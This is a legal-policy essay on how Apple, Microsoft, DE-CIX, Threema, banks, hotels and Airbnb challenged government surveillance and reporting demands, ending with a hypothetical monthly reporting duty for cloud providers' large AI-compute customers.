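The Home Secretary's evidence was that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the existence of a notice. Her department had investigated newspaper reports that cited government sources and identified no source. But it gave the judges no details of those inquiries and no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done harm, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

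On 19 November the tribunal ruled against her and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Its judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, and noted that people could find out by asking Google's chatbot. They also found that government sources had briefed The Times and the Financial Times with authorisation from ministers, senior officials or special advisers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*.

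The government had also allowed Apple to discuss the matter with American officials. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson had told the tribunal that Apple could brief the Vice President, the Attorney General and their staff, but could not give Congress further details. The judges treated this permission as another departure from the government's policy. Both findings helped persuade them that confirmation would not damage national security, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a note from the chambers that had barristers on both sides.

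The judges still accepted that they should normally defer to the government on national security. But they relied on a 2025 High Court decision that how much a court should respect an official assessment depends on how confident the court is in the way officials prepared it. That decision arose from a case in which MI5 had given false evidence. Keenan and Basri think the present ruling is arguably one of the consequences of that case. They also say this is the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

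The content of the notice is still secret. The judges agreed that publishing everything would harm national security, but said some details might be safe to reveal and left that decision for later. Computer Weekly obtained court documents from the first case that described a notice covering the interception of communications and several categories of data in iCloud backups.

Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide the first two entirely in public. One of these two is whether the power covers interception outside the United Kingdom. The Act allows a notice to require work abroad, which helps the government, but Apple can argue that a power to demand work abroad is different from a power to intercept messages there.

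The other public ground concerns whether the government can use a notice to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. Apple may find this ground harder to win, because the Act lists "the security of" telecommunications services among the subjects that obligations may cover. It could still argue that these words let the minister require a company to remove protection for a particular warrant, but do not let her decide which kinds of encryption the company may sell.

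### The government's case for notices and for secrecy

After the November ruling, the government defended the notice in a statement to Martin. It argued that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals should not be beyond the reach of the law, and that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels. It added that it never has direct access to a company's systems. It said that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". It concluded that elected governments and independent judges should make decisions about public safety, not the boardrooms of technology companies.

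The comparison with a house search is persuasive about the warrant, because agencies would still need authorisation to read someone's data. But searching one house does not make every other house easier to enter. Critics of the notice, including Gabbard and Privacy International, mainly worry that hackers or foreign governments might also find and use whatever the company must build. The statement does not answer that concern. Its description of the notice as merely preserving an ability is fair for people who never turned on Advanced Data Protection, because Apple could already supply their data. For those who had turned it on, Apple would have had to create an ability it had deliberately given up.

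The argument for "neither confirm nor deny" is that the government needs to give the same answer every time. If officials denied the existence of notices when there were none and stayed silent when there were, a suspect could infer from their silence which services the authorities could read. British governments have taken this approach to interception since the nineteenth century.

The policy still makes sense for a notice that nobody has reported, because confirming it might prompt suspects to move to another service. It made much less sense for Apple's notice, because several newspapers had described it and a well-known product had disappeared from one country. Officials had also briefed journalists, and a policy that depends on consistency is hard to maintain after that.

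Doubts about secrecy have also come from Britain's own intelligence community. In 2018 technical officials from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ argued that details of any such access scheme would probably become public anyway, and that criminals would not simply switch services when they learned of it. Sir Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, said in 2025 that the intelligence agencies needed to be more open to keep public support.

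The government had won on the same point before the Information Commissioner, who in February 2026 let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held a notice to Apple (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). That decision rested on a freedom of information exemption for material connected with the security agencies, which applies whether or not disclosure would be harmful. The tribunal did have to consider harm, so it was a better place to test the policy.

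### What each form of pressure achieved

American diplomacy probably did the most to change the notice. If the press reports are right, the British government replaced a demand covering users worldwide with one limited to British users, after months of complaints from the President, the Vice President and the Director of National Intelligence. British officials said they wanted a way out because the Americans were annoyed. Apple's lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the change came without a judgment on the notice's legality. Few companies could expect another government to help them like this. The United States was also protecting its own citizens, and its interest apparently faded once the notice no longer covered them.

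Withdrawing Advanced Data Protection had a more mixed result. Apple avoided building a way into the protected accounts, as far as outsiders can tell, and kept the setting available in other countries. The withdrawal also let the public see an effect of the notice, though Apple could not legally explain it. But new British users lost the protection at once, and the authorities gained most of what a notice limited to Britain would seek. Martin suggests that Apple had in effect complied. That seems largely right for people in Britain who had not turned the setting on, and who still could not in November 2026. It is less clear for those who already had, and it was not true of users abroad under the notice as first reported.

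Withdrawing a product is therefore a poor way to protect existing customers from surveillance, although it can protect a company's design and its reputation elsewhere. It may also discourage governments that want to keep a popular service in their country. Apple's withdrawal of the setting evidently did not deter the British government, which issued a second notice seven months later.

Litigation has so far produced two rulings against secrecy but none on whether the notice is legal. The second ruling is valuable because it lets the lawyers discuss the notice openly at trial instead of treating its existence as hypothetical. But Apple, which had filed its first claim by the end of February 2025, will have waited about two years for a trial, whereas the American FISA Court normally has 30 days to decide a provider's challenge.

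The government can also end a case by replacing the notice, as it apparently did in 2025. If it did so again, Apple might have to start a third claim. If the second notice dates from September 2025, as reported, it will expire in September 2027 unless the minister renews it or adds to it. A judgment could come before then, but an appeal might not finish in time.

The campaign groups helped to bring the case into the open. They wrote to the tribunal before the first hearing, where the tribunal's counsel presented arguments from their point of view. More importantly, of the two challenges, only theirs was still before the tribunal from October 2025 until Apple returned in July 2026. The government could not end it just by changing Apple's notice, because the groups are challenging the whole system of notices.

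None of these claimants had received a notice, yet the tribunal has allowed their case to proceed for more than 20 months. In an American federal court, the rule in *Clapper* would probably have stopped a similar lawsuit at the start. The groups still depend on Apple for the facts because they have not seen the notice and the judges exclude them from any argument about its contents.

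## Objections by cloud and network operators: Microsoft, DE-CIX and Threema

Apple is still waiting for a court to decide whether its notice is lawful. Microsoft, the Frankfurt internet exchange DE-CIX and the Swiss messaging company Threema got public judgments on the orders they disputed. Microsoft and Threema each won with an argument about what a statute meant. DE-CIX tried to defend the secrecy of its users' communications, but the judges held that it had no right to do so.

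### Microsoft and the emails in Ireland

In 2013 the US government served a warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington state. The government wanted information about an email account that it believed someone was using for drug trafficking, according to *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot* (Howe, 2018). The warrant came under the Stored Communications Act, which governs access to messages held by email and storage companies. A judge had approved this particular search, whereas judges do not approve individual searches under a Section 702 directive.

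Microsoft found that the account's contents were on servers in Dublin. It complied with the part of the warrant that covered data in the United States, according to FindLaw's *Microsoft v. US* (2016), and asked the court to cancel the rest. A magistrate judge and then a district judge refused, and the district judge later held Microsoft in civil contempt. According to Midpage's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, the contempt finding followed an agreement between the two sides. It was apparently a formality that let Microsoft appeal, whereas in Yahoo's case the government had proposed a fine that doubled every week.

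Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland because American law does not apply overseas. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has indicated otherwise. This presumption helped Microsoft, but it did not settle whether the search would take place in the United States or Ireland. If Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails and hand them over in the United States, no American official would need to go to Ireland. But the emails were on a machine in Dublin, where Irish law applies.

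On 14 July 2016, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft in *Microsoft v. United States*. They told the district court to quash the warrant to the extent that it required Microsoft to "collect, import, and produce" customers' content from abroad, according to the National Law Review.

One of the three, Lynch (2016), agreed with the result but thought the government's arguments were stronger than the main opinion acknowledged. He saw the dispute as one about the international reach of American law, not about privacy, and thought Congress needed to revise "a badly outdated statute". He seems right that it wasn't about privacy, because if Microsoft had kept the same emails in an American data centre, the same warrant would have obtained them without objection from the company. The ruling protected only customers whose data Microsoft stored abroad.

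That was still valuable to Microsoft, which sells email and storage around the world. If an American warrant could reach every data centre the company owned, a foreign business or government would have a reason to choose a local competitor. Microsoft therefore probably had a commercial reason to spend years fighting over one account.

### How the CLOUD Act ended the case

The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard argument in late February 2018. On 23 March, before the justices had ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act). The act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). Microsoft could therefore no longer rely on the servers being in Dublin.

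The government then obtained a new warrant for the same information. On 17 April the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declared the case moot, meaning the parties had nothing left to dispute. It vacated the appeals court's judgment and told the lower courts to vacate the contempt finding and the original refusal to quash the warrant. According to The Media Institute (2018), Microsoft had agreed that the case was moot on condition that the Court also vacate earlier rulings.

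Microsoft's victory lasted 20 months. The company ended the case with no contempt finding against it, but the government got a rule that applies to every provider covered by the Stored Communications Act. Lynch had asked Congress to revise the statute, so the case may have hastened the change that defeated Microsoft's argument. But Congress might well have acted anyway, because providers that store data abroad would eventually have raised the same problem.

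### DE-CIX and the copying of internet traffic

DE-CIX runs an internet exchange in Frankfurt, where separate networks pass traffic to one another. The exchange was the world's largest by data volume when DE-CIX went to court. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), uses it for "strategic" surveillance, copying whole streams of traffic and searching them for signs of particular dangers instead of monitoring a known suspect's line.

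The rules are in the G10 Act, named after Article 10 of the German constitution, which protects the secrecy of telecommunications. The surveillance that DE-CIX challenged worked as follows:

1. The BND asked the Interior Ministry for permission to monitor communications about one kind of danger for three months. The three kinds in this case were international terrorism, arms proliferation and cyber threats.
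2. A supervisory body, the G10 Commission, declared the surveillance permissible and necessary.
3. The ministry issued a surveillance order to the BND, listing the transmission routes it could monitor.
4. The ministry issued a separate assistance order, which required DE-CIX to help.
5. The BND emailed DE-CIX a table showing which of the permitted routes it actually wanted.

DE-CIX could supply the traffic in two ways. It could either set its equipment to copy a customer's data stream to a connection the BND rented, or fit a splitter into the customer's fibre-optic cable so that part of the light went down the agency's own cable. Both methods delivered a complete copy to a BND data centre. DE-CIX also gave the BND a monthly list of its customers and the connections each rented, which would have helped the agency find a particular network's traffic.

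The BND sorted the communications itself. Its equipment was supposed to destroy any that the order did not cover, and official oversight bodies were supposed to check this. DE-CIX could therefore see how much it handed over but not what the agency kept.

DE-CIX sued on 16 September 2016 and later extended its claim to nine assistance orders issued over three successive periods. It argued that the BND was capturing purely domestic German communications along with international ones, and had no legal basis to collect the domestic ones. It also considered the surveillance powers themselves disproportionate. The government denied that the BND was collecting domestic traffic and added that DE-CIX was not entitled to raise the matter.

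DE-CIX could sue openly, although the orders concerned secret intelligence work. Fortune (2016) reported the lawsuit on the day the company filed it. DE-CIX's only shareholder was an association representing more than 800 internet businesses, which may have made it more willing to sue for the industry's benefit.

### Why DE-CIX could not invoke its users' secrecy

Germany's Federal Administrative Court dismissed DE-CIX's claim on 30 May 2018. The court is the first and last instance for cases about the BND, so DE-CIX had no ordinary appeal. The judgment, *Verpflichtung eines Telekommunikationsunternehmens zur Mitwirkung an Maßnahmen der strategischen Fernmeldeüberwachung* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2018), allowed DE-CIX to contest the assistance orders but not the surveillance orders behind them.

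The court accepted that the assistance orders affected DE-CIX's own constitutional right to practise an occupation, because they took up its staff, equipment and expertise. But German courts review an official act only if it could violate the claimant's own rights. The judges would not examine the surveillance orders, because those orders authorised the BND to act and did not require DE-CIX to do anything.

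DE-CIX tried to get past this obstacle by invoking Article 10. If the secrecy of telecommunications belonged to the exchange as well as its users, the judges would have had to consider whether the surveillance was lawful. They rejected the argument for three main reasons:

- Article 10 protects the people who communicate. DE-CIX only passes their data along, and has no influence over what they say or to whom. It could not act as a trustee for their rights either.
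- The state decides on the surveillance and is solely responsible for it. The company is an auxiliary with no choice about whether to help, and its customers cannot hold it liable if the surveillance proves unlawful.
- Other laws already require private telecommunications companies to keep their customers' communications confidential. The judges thought these duties were enough to protect users after Germany privatised its state telephone monopoly in the 1990s.

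The judges contrasted DE-CIX with a press wholesaler, who can invoke the freedom of the press. A wholesaler can be punished for distributing publications that are illegal to sell to minors, so he has to check what he distributes, a responsibility DE-CIX did not have.

Liability protection weakens a company's financial reason to object, and under this reasoning it also helped to remove DE-CIX's legal basis for objecting on behalf of its users. American providers have liability protection too, yet the statute in Yahoo's case let the company raise its customers' rights.

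The court noted that people affected by the surveillance could bring their own claims. But they would have to show an identifiable interference with their communications, and much the same requirement had stopped the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. At the hearing, DE-CIX said the BND was also capturing the company's own communications. The judges replied that DE-CIX would have to bring a separate claim as a user.

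The judges also limited what the government had to tell the company. DE-CIX was entitled to know the reason for the surveillance, how long it would last, which routes it covered and which agency would carry it out. It had no right to information about the G10 Commission's involvement, because that review protects the people under surveillance, not the operator. DE-CIX cited a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, under which authorities must show communications companies the authorisation before getting access to the data, but the German judges thought the situations were not comparable.

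The G10 Act lets the BND monitor "transmission routes", and DE-CIX argued that an exchange is switching equipment, not a transmission route. The judges said the company could not contest that part of the surveillance order, and that the argument was wrong in any case. The BND was tapping the line that each network rented to reach the exchange, which is a transmission route.

That left the burden on the company itself, and DE-CIX confirmed at the hearing that the technical work was not particularly demanding. The court therefore found the duty proportionate and added that the state did not have to reimburse the cost. The most troubling consequence of the ruling seems to be that a company that can invoke only its own rights has a weak case whenever an order is easy to carry out, even if the order affects millions of people. Copying everything on a cable may well be easier for the operator than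 picking out one person's messages.

The court never decided whether the BND was collecting domestic communications, although that had been DE-CIX's main public complaint, as reported in *German spy agency can keep tabs on internet hubs* (2018).

### What later German proceedings changed

In October 2018 DE-CIX (2018) announced a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court, again about access to domestic traffic. In March of that year it had filed a second lawsuit over orders under the BND Act, a separate law for communications between foreigners abroad. The Federal Administrative Court suspended the second lawsuit in November 2019, and the constitutional complaint was still pending in May 2020.

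By then, other claimants had obtained much of what DE-CIX wanted. On 19 May 2020, ruling on a complaint by Reporters Without Borders and other journalists' organisations, the Constitutional Court found central parts of the BND Act unconstitutional and held that Article 10 also protects foreigners outside Germany. DE-CIX (2020) welcomed the judgment, saying that it vindicated the company and settled most of its objections.

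A second ruling concerned the G10 Act itself. In *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig* (2024), dated 8 October, the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held that the power to monitor traffic for cyber threats violated Article 10. It reasoned that people now depend so heavily on electronic communication that the power's reach is extraordinary and no longer comparable to that of the surveillance it had considered in 1999. The court let the power continue, subject to conditions, until 31 December 2026 at the latest.

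Three of the nine orders that DE-CIX had contested relied on this cyber power. The Federal Administrative Court had declined to examine the surveillance behind them, and six years later the Constitutional Court found the power unconstitutional. But the complaint came from Amnesty International's German section and several individuals, who could invoke Article 10 as people who communicate. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2016), a civil rights group, had published their arguments.

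The court did not need to decide in either constitutional ruling whether an operator may raise its users' rights. The restriction on operators matters less in Germany than it would in the United States, because journalists and campaigners obtained German rulings on the surveillance laws, which similar American plaintiffs could not do in *Clapper*. But the German route is slow. The Amnesty complaint took about eight years, and the BND could keep using the cyber power for up to two more.

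Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed a large reform of intelligence law on 13 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, written for Reporters Without Borders, Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026) agreed that the 2024 ruling had made a reform necessary. They objected that the government had given outside groups ten days to comment on a 707-page draft, and they thought the draft protected journalists' sources too weakly.

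The government used the reform to strengthen its agencies as well as to repair the law. For example, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that ministers wanted the BND to be able to shut down servers used by state-backed hackers. The bill also moved oversight to a single body, the Independent Control Council. A successful constitutional complaint can therefore force a parliament to reconsider a surveillance power without reducing surveillance overall.

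### Threema and the two classes of provider

Threema makes an encrypted app for messages and calls, which had more than nine million users by 2021. Its dispute was about classification. Swiss surveillance law divides communications companies into classes, and the class determines how much a company must do:

- A *telecommunications service provider* transmits information for other people by cable or radio. It has the full set of duties.
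- A *provider of derived communication services* relies on somebody else's telecommunications service to let people communicate. It generally has lighter duties.

On 13 December 2018 the Swiss surveillance service declared that Threema belonged to the first class and ordered it to carry out surveillance. Strebel and Koch explain in *Threema is Not Obliged to Monitor and Unencrypt Data* that the service wanted decrypted communications data in real time, but not the content of messages. The classification would also have required Threema to collect and retain certain user data, according to PortSwigger's *Threema, the European rival to Signal, wins pivotal privacy battle*.

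Eight days after the order, Threema told the service that it was willing to comply by the deadline of 28 December but reserved the right to contest the order later. It filed its appeal in January 2019. In May 2020 the Swiss Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the first court to hear the appeal, cancelled the whole order (*Urteil A-550/2019*, 2020). The Swiss justice department then appealed.

Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, dismissed that appeal on 29 April 2021 (*Urteil 2C_544/2020*). The judges started from the statute's wording. Threema did not sell internet access, and its terms of use excluded liability for internet failures. Its customers had to get a connection from another company, which carried their messages.

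Threema moved some data by cable inside its building, between its servers and its internet connection, and fed its users' messages into the internet. The judges held that neither activity was transmission on behalf of others, because in ordinary language that phrase means carrying information all the way from the sender to the recipient. If feeding data into the internet were enough, almost every online service would belong to the first class and the second would be nearly empty.

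The parliamentary debates further weakened the government's position. While writing the law, members had named the messaging services WhatsApp, Skype and Threema itself as examples of derived services.

The justice department argued that the court should interpret the law in light of present conditions. Networks and services had become separate businesses, it said, and customers wanted one company to be responsible for the whole service. The judges replied that this was already true when Parliament passed the law. A court may adapt an old statute to developments that the legislature could not foresee, they said, but Parliament had plainly foreseen services like Threema.

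The ruling helped other companies. Later in 2021 the lower court reached a similar conclusion about the email service of Proton, another Swiss privacy company, according to the law firm VISCHER's *Eingeschränkte Fernmeldeüberwachung auch bei E-Mail-Dienst* (2021). The court did not classify Proton's virtual private network, which carries customers' internet traffic and had some features of telecommunications. It sent that question back to the surveillance service because neither side had supplied enough information. A company that carries more of its customers' traffic probably has a weaker claim to the class with lighter surveillance duties.

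Despite its victory, Threema could still face the heavier duties. The same law lets the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, impose some or all of them on derived services that have great economic importance or a large number of users. It can do so by ordinance, without a new law from Parliament. Threema, with more than nine million users, would be an obvious candidate. The judges cited this power as a reason not to broaden the definition, because Parliament had known that gaps in surveillance might remain and had given the government a way to close them.

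### Whose rights the companies could assert

Microsoft and Threema each argued that a statute did not authorise what the government demanded of them. They did not need to assert anyone else's rights, because a company can usually make that argument against a demand addressed to it. DE-CIX also contested the orders addressed to it, but its main complaint was about what the BND did with other people's communications. The judges did not let it bring that complaint on the basis of its own occupational freedom.

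Arguments about a statute are easier to bring, but a legislature can undo the result. Congress did this to Microsoft in 2018 and much the same in 2024 to the unnamed provider that had won in the FISA Court. Threema's position is less secure than theirs was in that the Swiss government can add duties without new legislation, but more secure in that the government can do so only for services of a certain size or importance. A small messaging company would keep the benefit of Threema's ruling until Parliament changed the law.

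The German constitutional rulings are harder to reverse. The Bundestag could replace the cyber power, but it could not simply pass the same one again. Some of the people whose communications were at stake won such a ruling from the Constitutional Court after the operator that had carried out orders under the power failed to get one from the Federal Administrative Court.

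## Objections to standing reporting duties: banks, hotels and Airbnb

A Section 702 directive requires a particular company to help the government, usually in secret, watch people it has picked out. A standing reporting duty is a published rule that requires every company in an industry to regularly give the government the same information about all its customers, or all customers of a certain kind. Officials do not need to suspect any of those customers, and the duty lasts until it is repealed. The orders for Verizon's phone records had features of both, because they covered nearly all its customers but came from a secret court.

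Compute reporting would be a standing duty, so the closest American precedents are disputes over bank, hotel and home-rental records. The rules were public, so the companies knew exactly what the government wanted and could sue openly. Airbnb got a ruling before its reporting duty took effect. The companies relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which protects business records as well as homes and private papers.

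### Banks and large cash transactions

Despite its name, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes bank customers' affairs easier for the government to examine. Congress had learned that some large banks were no longer copying the cheques they handled, which deprived investigators of evidence. It had also learned that Americans were using banks in secretive foreign countries to evade taxes and other laws. The Act left the details to the Treasury, whose rules imposed two kinds of duty:

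- *Record-keeping.* Banks had to record who their customers were and copy cheques drawn on them for more than $100, an exemption that spared about 90% of personal cheques. They had to keep most records for five years. Investigators could see them only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena, which is a formal demand for documents.
- *Reporting.* Banks had to tell the Internal Revenue Service about any cash transaction over $10,000 and identify the customer, unless the customer was an established one whose business normally handled such sums. People also had to report foreign bank accounts and any movement of more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border. Investigators needed no subpoena for these reports, and other agencies could ask the Treasury for them in writing.

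In June 1972 a bank, a bankers' association, the ACLU and several bank customers sued. A lower court upheld most of the rules but struck down the reports on domestic cash transactions, because the Act was broad enough to let the Treasury demand the details of almost any payment. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision and upheld all the duties, six to three.

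Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, thought the record-keeping duty involved no search, since banks gave the government nothing until they were served with legal process. The banks complained that the Act made them the government's agents in spying on their customers. He replied that banks were parties to their customers' transactions and earned money from them, and that many had kept such records voluntarily. The cost was also modest. Bank of America had spent $392,000 on copying in 1971, about 0.2% of its net income.

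The reports were harder to justify, because the government received them without having to ask. Rehnquist relied on *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which held that companies have a weaker right to privacy than individuals. Under *Morton Salt*, a demand for information from a company is reasonable if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is specific enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. The bank reports met this test because they covered only "abnormally large transactions in currency". He added that the lower court should have judged the reports the Treasury actually required, not those it might require later.

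### Who could not sue

The Court did not decide whether the reports violated the customers' own Fourth Amendment rights, because none of the customers who sued had claimed to make cash transactions over $10,000. They had therefore not shown that a bank would report them. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* failed for a similar reason, but they had no way to find out whether the government was listening to them. A bank customer who had deposited $15,000 in cash would know that the published rule applied.

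The banks could not raise these claims for their customers either, a ruling the government later cited against Yahoo. Rehnquist explained it only briefly. Elsewhere in the opinion, he acknowledged that courts sometimes let one party rely on a wrong done to another, so a reporting law with a right of challenge like the Protect America Act's might still let companies raise their customers' claims.

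The ACLU feared that investigators would use its bank records to identify its members. The Court considered this claim premature because nobody had yet demanded the records. The ACLU had pointed out that it might never get the chance to object, because a bank could hand over the records without telling it.

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the result but warned that significantly extending the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. He wrote that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that officials could read the reports without asking a judge. Powell and Blackmun provided two of the government's six votes, so it might well have lost if the Treasury had demanded reports on ordinary payments.

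Douglas (1974), one of the three dissenters, thought the existing rules already went too far. He argued that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", because they show his doctors, political allies, religion and reading. He also objected that earlier record-keeping laws had served to monitor the business that kept the records, whereas this one used banks to monitor other people. The majority answered that employers and stockbrokers already reported other people's income to the tax authorities.

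### Why customers have little protection

The ACLU's worry soon proved realistic. In 1973 federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia served subpoenas on two banks where a suspect, Mitch Miller, had accounts. The banks had kept his records under the Bank Secrecy Act, and they let the agents copy them without telling him. Miller later asked the trial court to exclude the evidence because the subpoenas were defective.

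Miller lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Powell, this time writing for the majority, held that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller had no constitutional interest in them. Powell reasoned that a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass the information to the government, even if he gave it for a limited purpose. He called the banks' failure to notify Miller "unattractive" but said it had no legal consequences. The Court used the same reasoning three years later in *Smith v. Maryland*, the decision on which the phone-records programme depended.

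In a footnote, Powell repeated his earlier warning, noting that the agents had used narrowly directed subpoenas and that the case did not involve a wide-ranging inquiry into people's personal affairs. In 2018 the Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* for records of where a person's mobile phone had been, because it thought they revealed too much. *Miller* still applies to most business records, so the company that holds them is usually the only one with a constitutional claim to keep them private.

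### Hotels and the right to a review

Hotel owners later won a useful procedural right. Los Angeles required every hotel to record its guests' names, addresses, vehicles, dates of stay and payment methods, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

A group of motel owners sued in 2003, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the duty to show the records on demand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the owners were entitled to pre-compliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker examine a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it. Without it, she reasoned, the police could search a hotel ten times a day to harass its owner, who could refuse only by risking arrest.

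The right to a review is narrow. The police can write their own subpoena without showing that the hotel has broken any rule, and a review happens only if the owner objects. An administrative judge inside the government can conduct the review. If the police fear that the owner will alter the register, they can guard it until the hearing. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the register, so that duty survived. Companies that refuse a Section 702 directive already have a comparable protection.

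*Patel* also made it easier to win a facial challenge, the kind Yahoo had attempted in 2008. The city argued that such a challenge must fail because some searches without a warrant are always lawful, such as those made in an emergency or with the owner's consent. Sotomayor replied that those searches do not depend on the ordinance, so they cannot make it constitutional.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

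The city also argued that hotels are "closely regulated". The Supreme Court had allowed inspections of closely regulated businesses without a warrant or prior review, because their industries had such a long history of government oversight that owners could not expect privacy. Sotomayor counted only four of these industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

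She kept hotels off the list for two reasons. Hotels are not inherently dangerous, although criminals can use them, like almost any business. The rules that applied to hotels, such as those on licences, taxes and clean linen, were also too much like the rules for other businesses. If such rules were enough, nearly every industry would count as closely regulated.

Sotomayor added that the ordinance would have failed even if hotels were a closely regulated industry, because inspections in such an industry must still meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the law must limit them with enough certainty and regularity to replace a warrant. The justices assumed that the city's interest was substantial. They did not accept that surprise inspections were necessary, given the police's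 other options, and the ordinance did not limit which hotels officers could search or how often.

Writing for SCOTUSblog in *Opinion analysis*, Little thought the decision required an opportunity for review in most government inspection programmes and appeared to narrow the exception. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, considered a quick look at a guest register entirely reasonable. He wrote that motels offer anonymity at low prices and that criminals have used them to hold smuggled migrants for ransom.

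### Airbnb and New York's monthly reports

The *Patel* ordinance required hotels to show officers their records on request. In 2018 New York City went further and ordered home-rental websites to submit their records every month. State law banned most apartment rentals of less than 30 days unless a permanent resident stayed in the home, and the city wanted to find violators. For each short-term rental, a website would have to report the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of nights, the fees and rent it collected, and the host's payment account or a code that stood for it.

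The mayor signed the law on 6 August 2018, and Airbnb sued 18 days later. Its competitor HomeAway also sued. Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019) reported that the law threatened to halve Airbnb's bookings in the city. Airbnb therefore had a strong commercial reason to object, although it argued its case on privacy grounds.

On 3 January 2019, a month before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge in Manhattan, Paul Engelmayer (2019), blocked it in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* The ruling rested on the companies' privacy, not their users', as the blog Data Protection Report noted. The city had argued that the data concerned hosts, not the websites. Engelmayer answered that the records were the companies' own property, as guest registers were the hotels' in *Patel*, and that the companies had good reasons to keep them private. Competitors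 could exploit the information, and customers might leave a website that gave it away. Both companies warned users that they might disclose data when the law required it, but he held that this affected only what users could expect and did not waive the companies' own rights.

Engelmayer then considered the scale of the city's demand. Airbnb had handled more than 700,000 New York bookings in 2016, and the law would have required data on every booking indefinitely, without any reason to suspect a particular host. He compared this to sending every website the same subpoena each month forever. An ordinary subpoena must have a limited scope, and he found no sign that the city had tried to limit this demand.

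The city replied that the data would help it enforce the housing law. The judge accepted this but thought the city had not shown that it needed all of it. The city had sent the two companies only 15 subpoenas, each about particular rentals, which was too few to prove that targeted requests could not work. If usefulness were enough, he wrote, a city could also demand every patient's medical records to look for billing fraud.

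The law also gave the companies no opportunity for review before they had to hand over the data or pay a penalty. The penalty for each missing listing was up to $1,500 or a year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater. The city's lawyer first said that each booking counted as a listing, which would have exposed Airbnb to more than $1 billion in penalties for 2016. The city later decided on one penalty per home per month, but Engelmayer thought even that could threaten a company's survival. He did not accept that the lawsuit itself was sufficient review, because it could not address a later demand that was unreasonable for a particular company.

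Two features of the law counted in the city's favour. Officials would not enter anyone's premises, and they could not choose which data to collect, because the law listed it precisely. Engelmayer also acknowledged that electronic records had made such reports easy to produce, but he did not think this justified their breadth. The German court that heard DE-CIX's claim had instead treated the ease of the work as evidence that the company's duty was proportionate.

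The decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who found only that the companies were likely to win, and it does not bind other courts. He was not persuaded by their separate arguments based on the Stored Communications Act and freedom of speech. According to the docket on Justia (2020), he paused the case on 14 February 2020 at both sides' request, before reaching a final judgment, and left the injunction in place.

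### A monthly report on large compute customers

Suppose that Congress required every cloud operator to send a federal agency a monthly list of customers whose use of AI chips passed a set threshold. The two invented versions below use a threshold but differ in almost everything else:

| | Narrow law | Broad law |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10,000 AI chips at once | More than one AI chip |
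| Contents | Customer's name and address, number of chips, dates | The same, plus fees, payment account and a description of each computing job |
| Purpose | Checking the safety of very large training runs | Finding any violation of federal law |
| Who sees the list | One safety regulator, in confidence | Any agency that asks |
| Review before a fine | Yes, by a judge | None |

If an operator rents AI chips to 200,000 customers and 20 of them use more than 10,000 chips at once, the narrow law produces 240 entries a year. The broad law could produce up to 2.4 million, more than three times the number of bookings that worried Engelmayer.

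**The customers' claims.** A customer above either threshold could show that the operator had to report it, so it would avoid the standing problem that the customers in *Shultz* had. It would probably still lose under *Miller*, because an operator learns a customer's name, chip use and dates by selling the service, much as a bank learns about a deposit. The job descriptions required by the broad law might be different. If the operator could write them only by examining the customer's own files, they would be more than sales records, and the customer could argue that they are as revealing as the phone locations in *Carpenter*.

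A compute provider could object on the basis of its own rights, without relying on its customers' rights. It could argue, as Airbnb did, that its customer list is its own property and that competitors would like to see it. A list of who is using 10,000 chips, and since when, might also reveal that an AI developer had begun training a new model. The government would cite *Shultz* and answer that the provider is a party to each rental, profits from it and already records it for billing.

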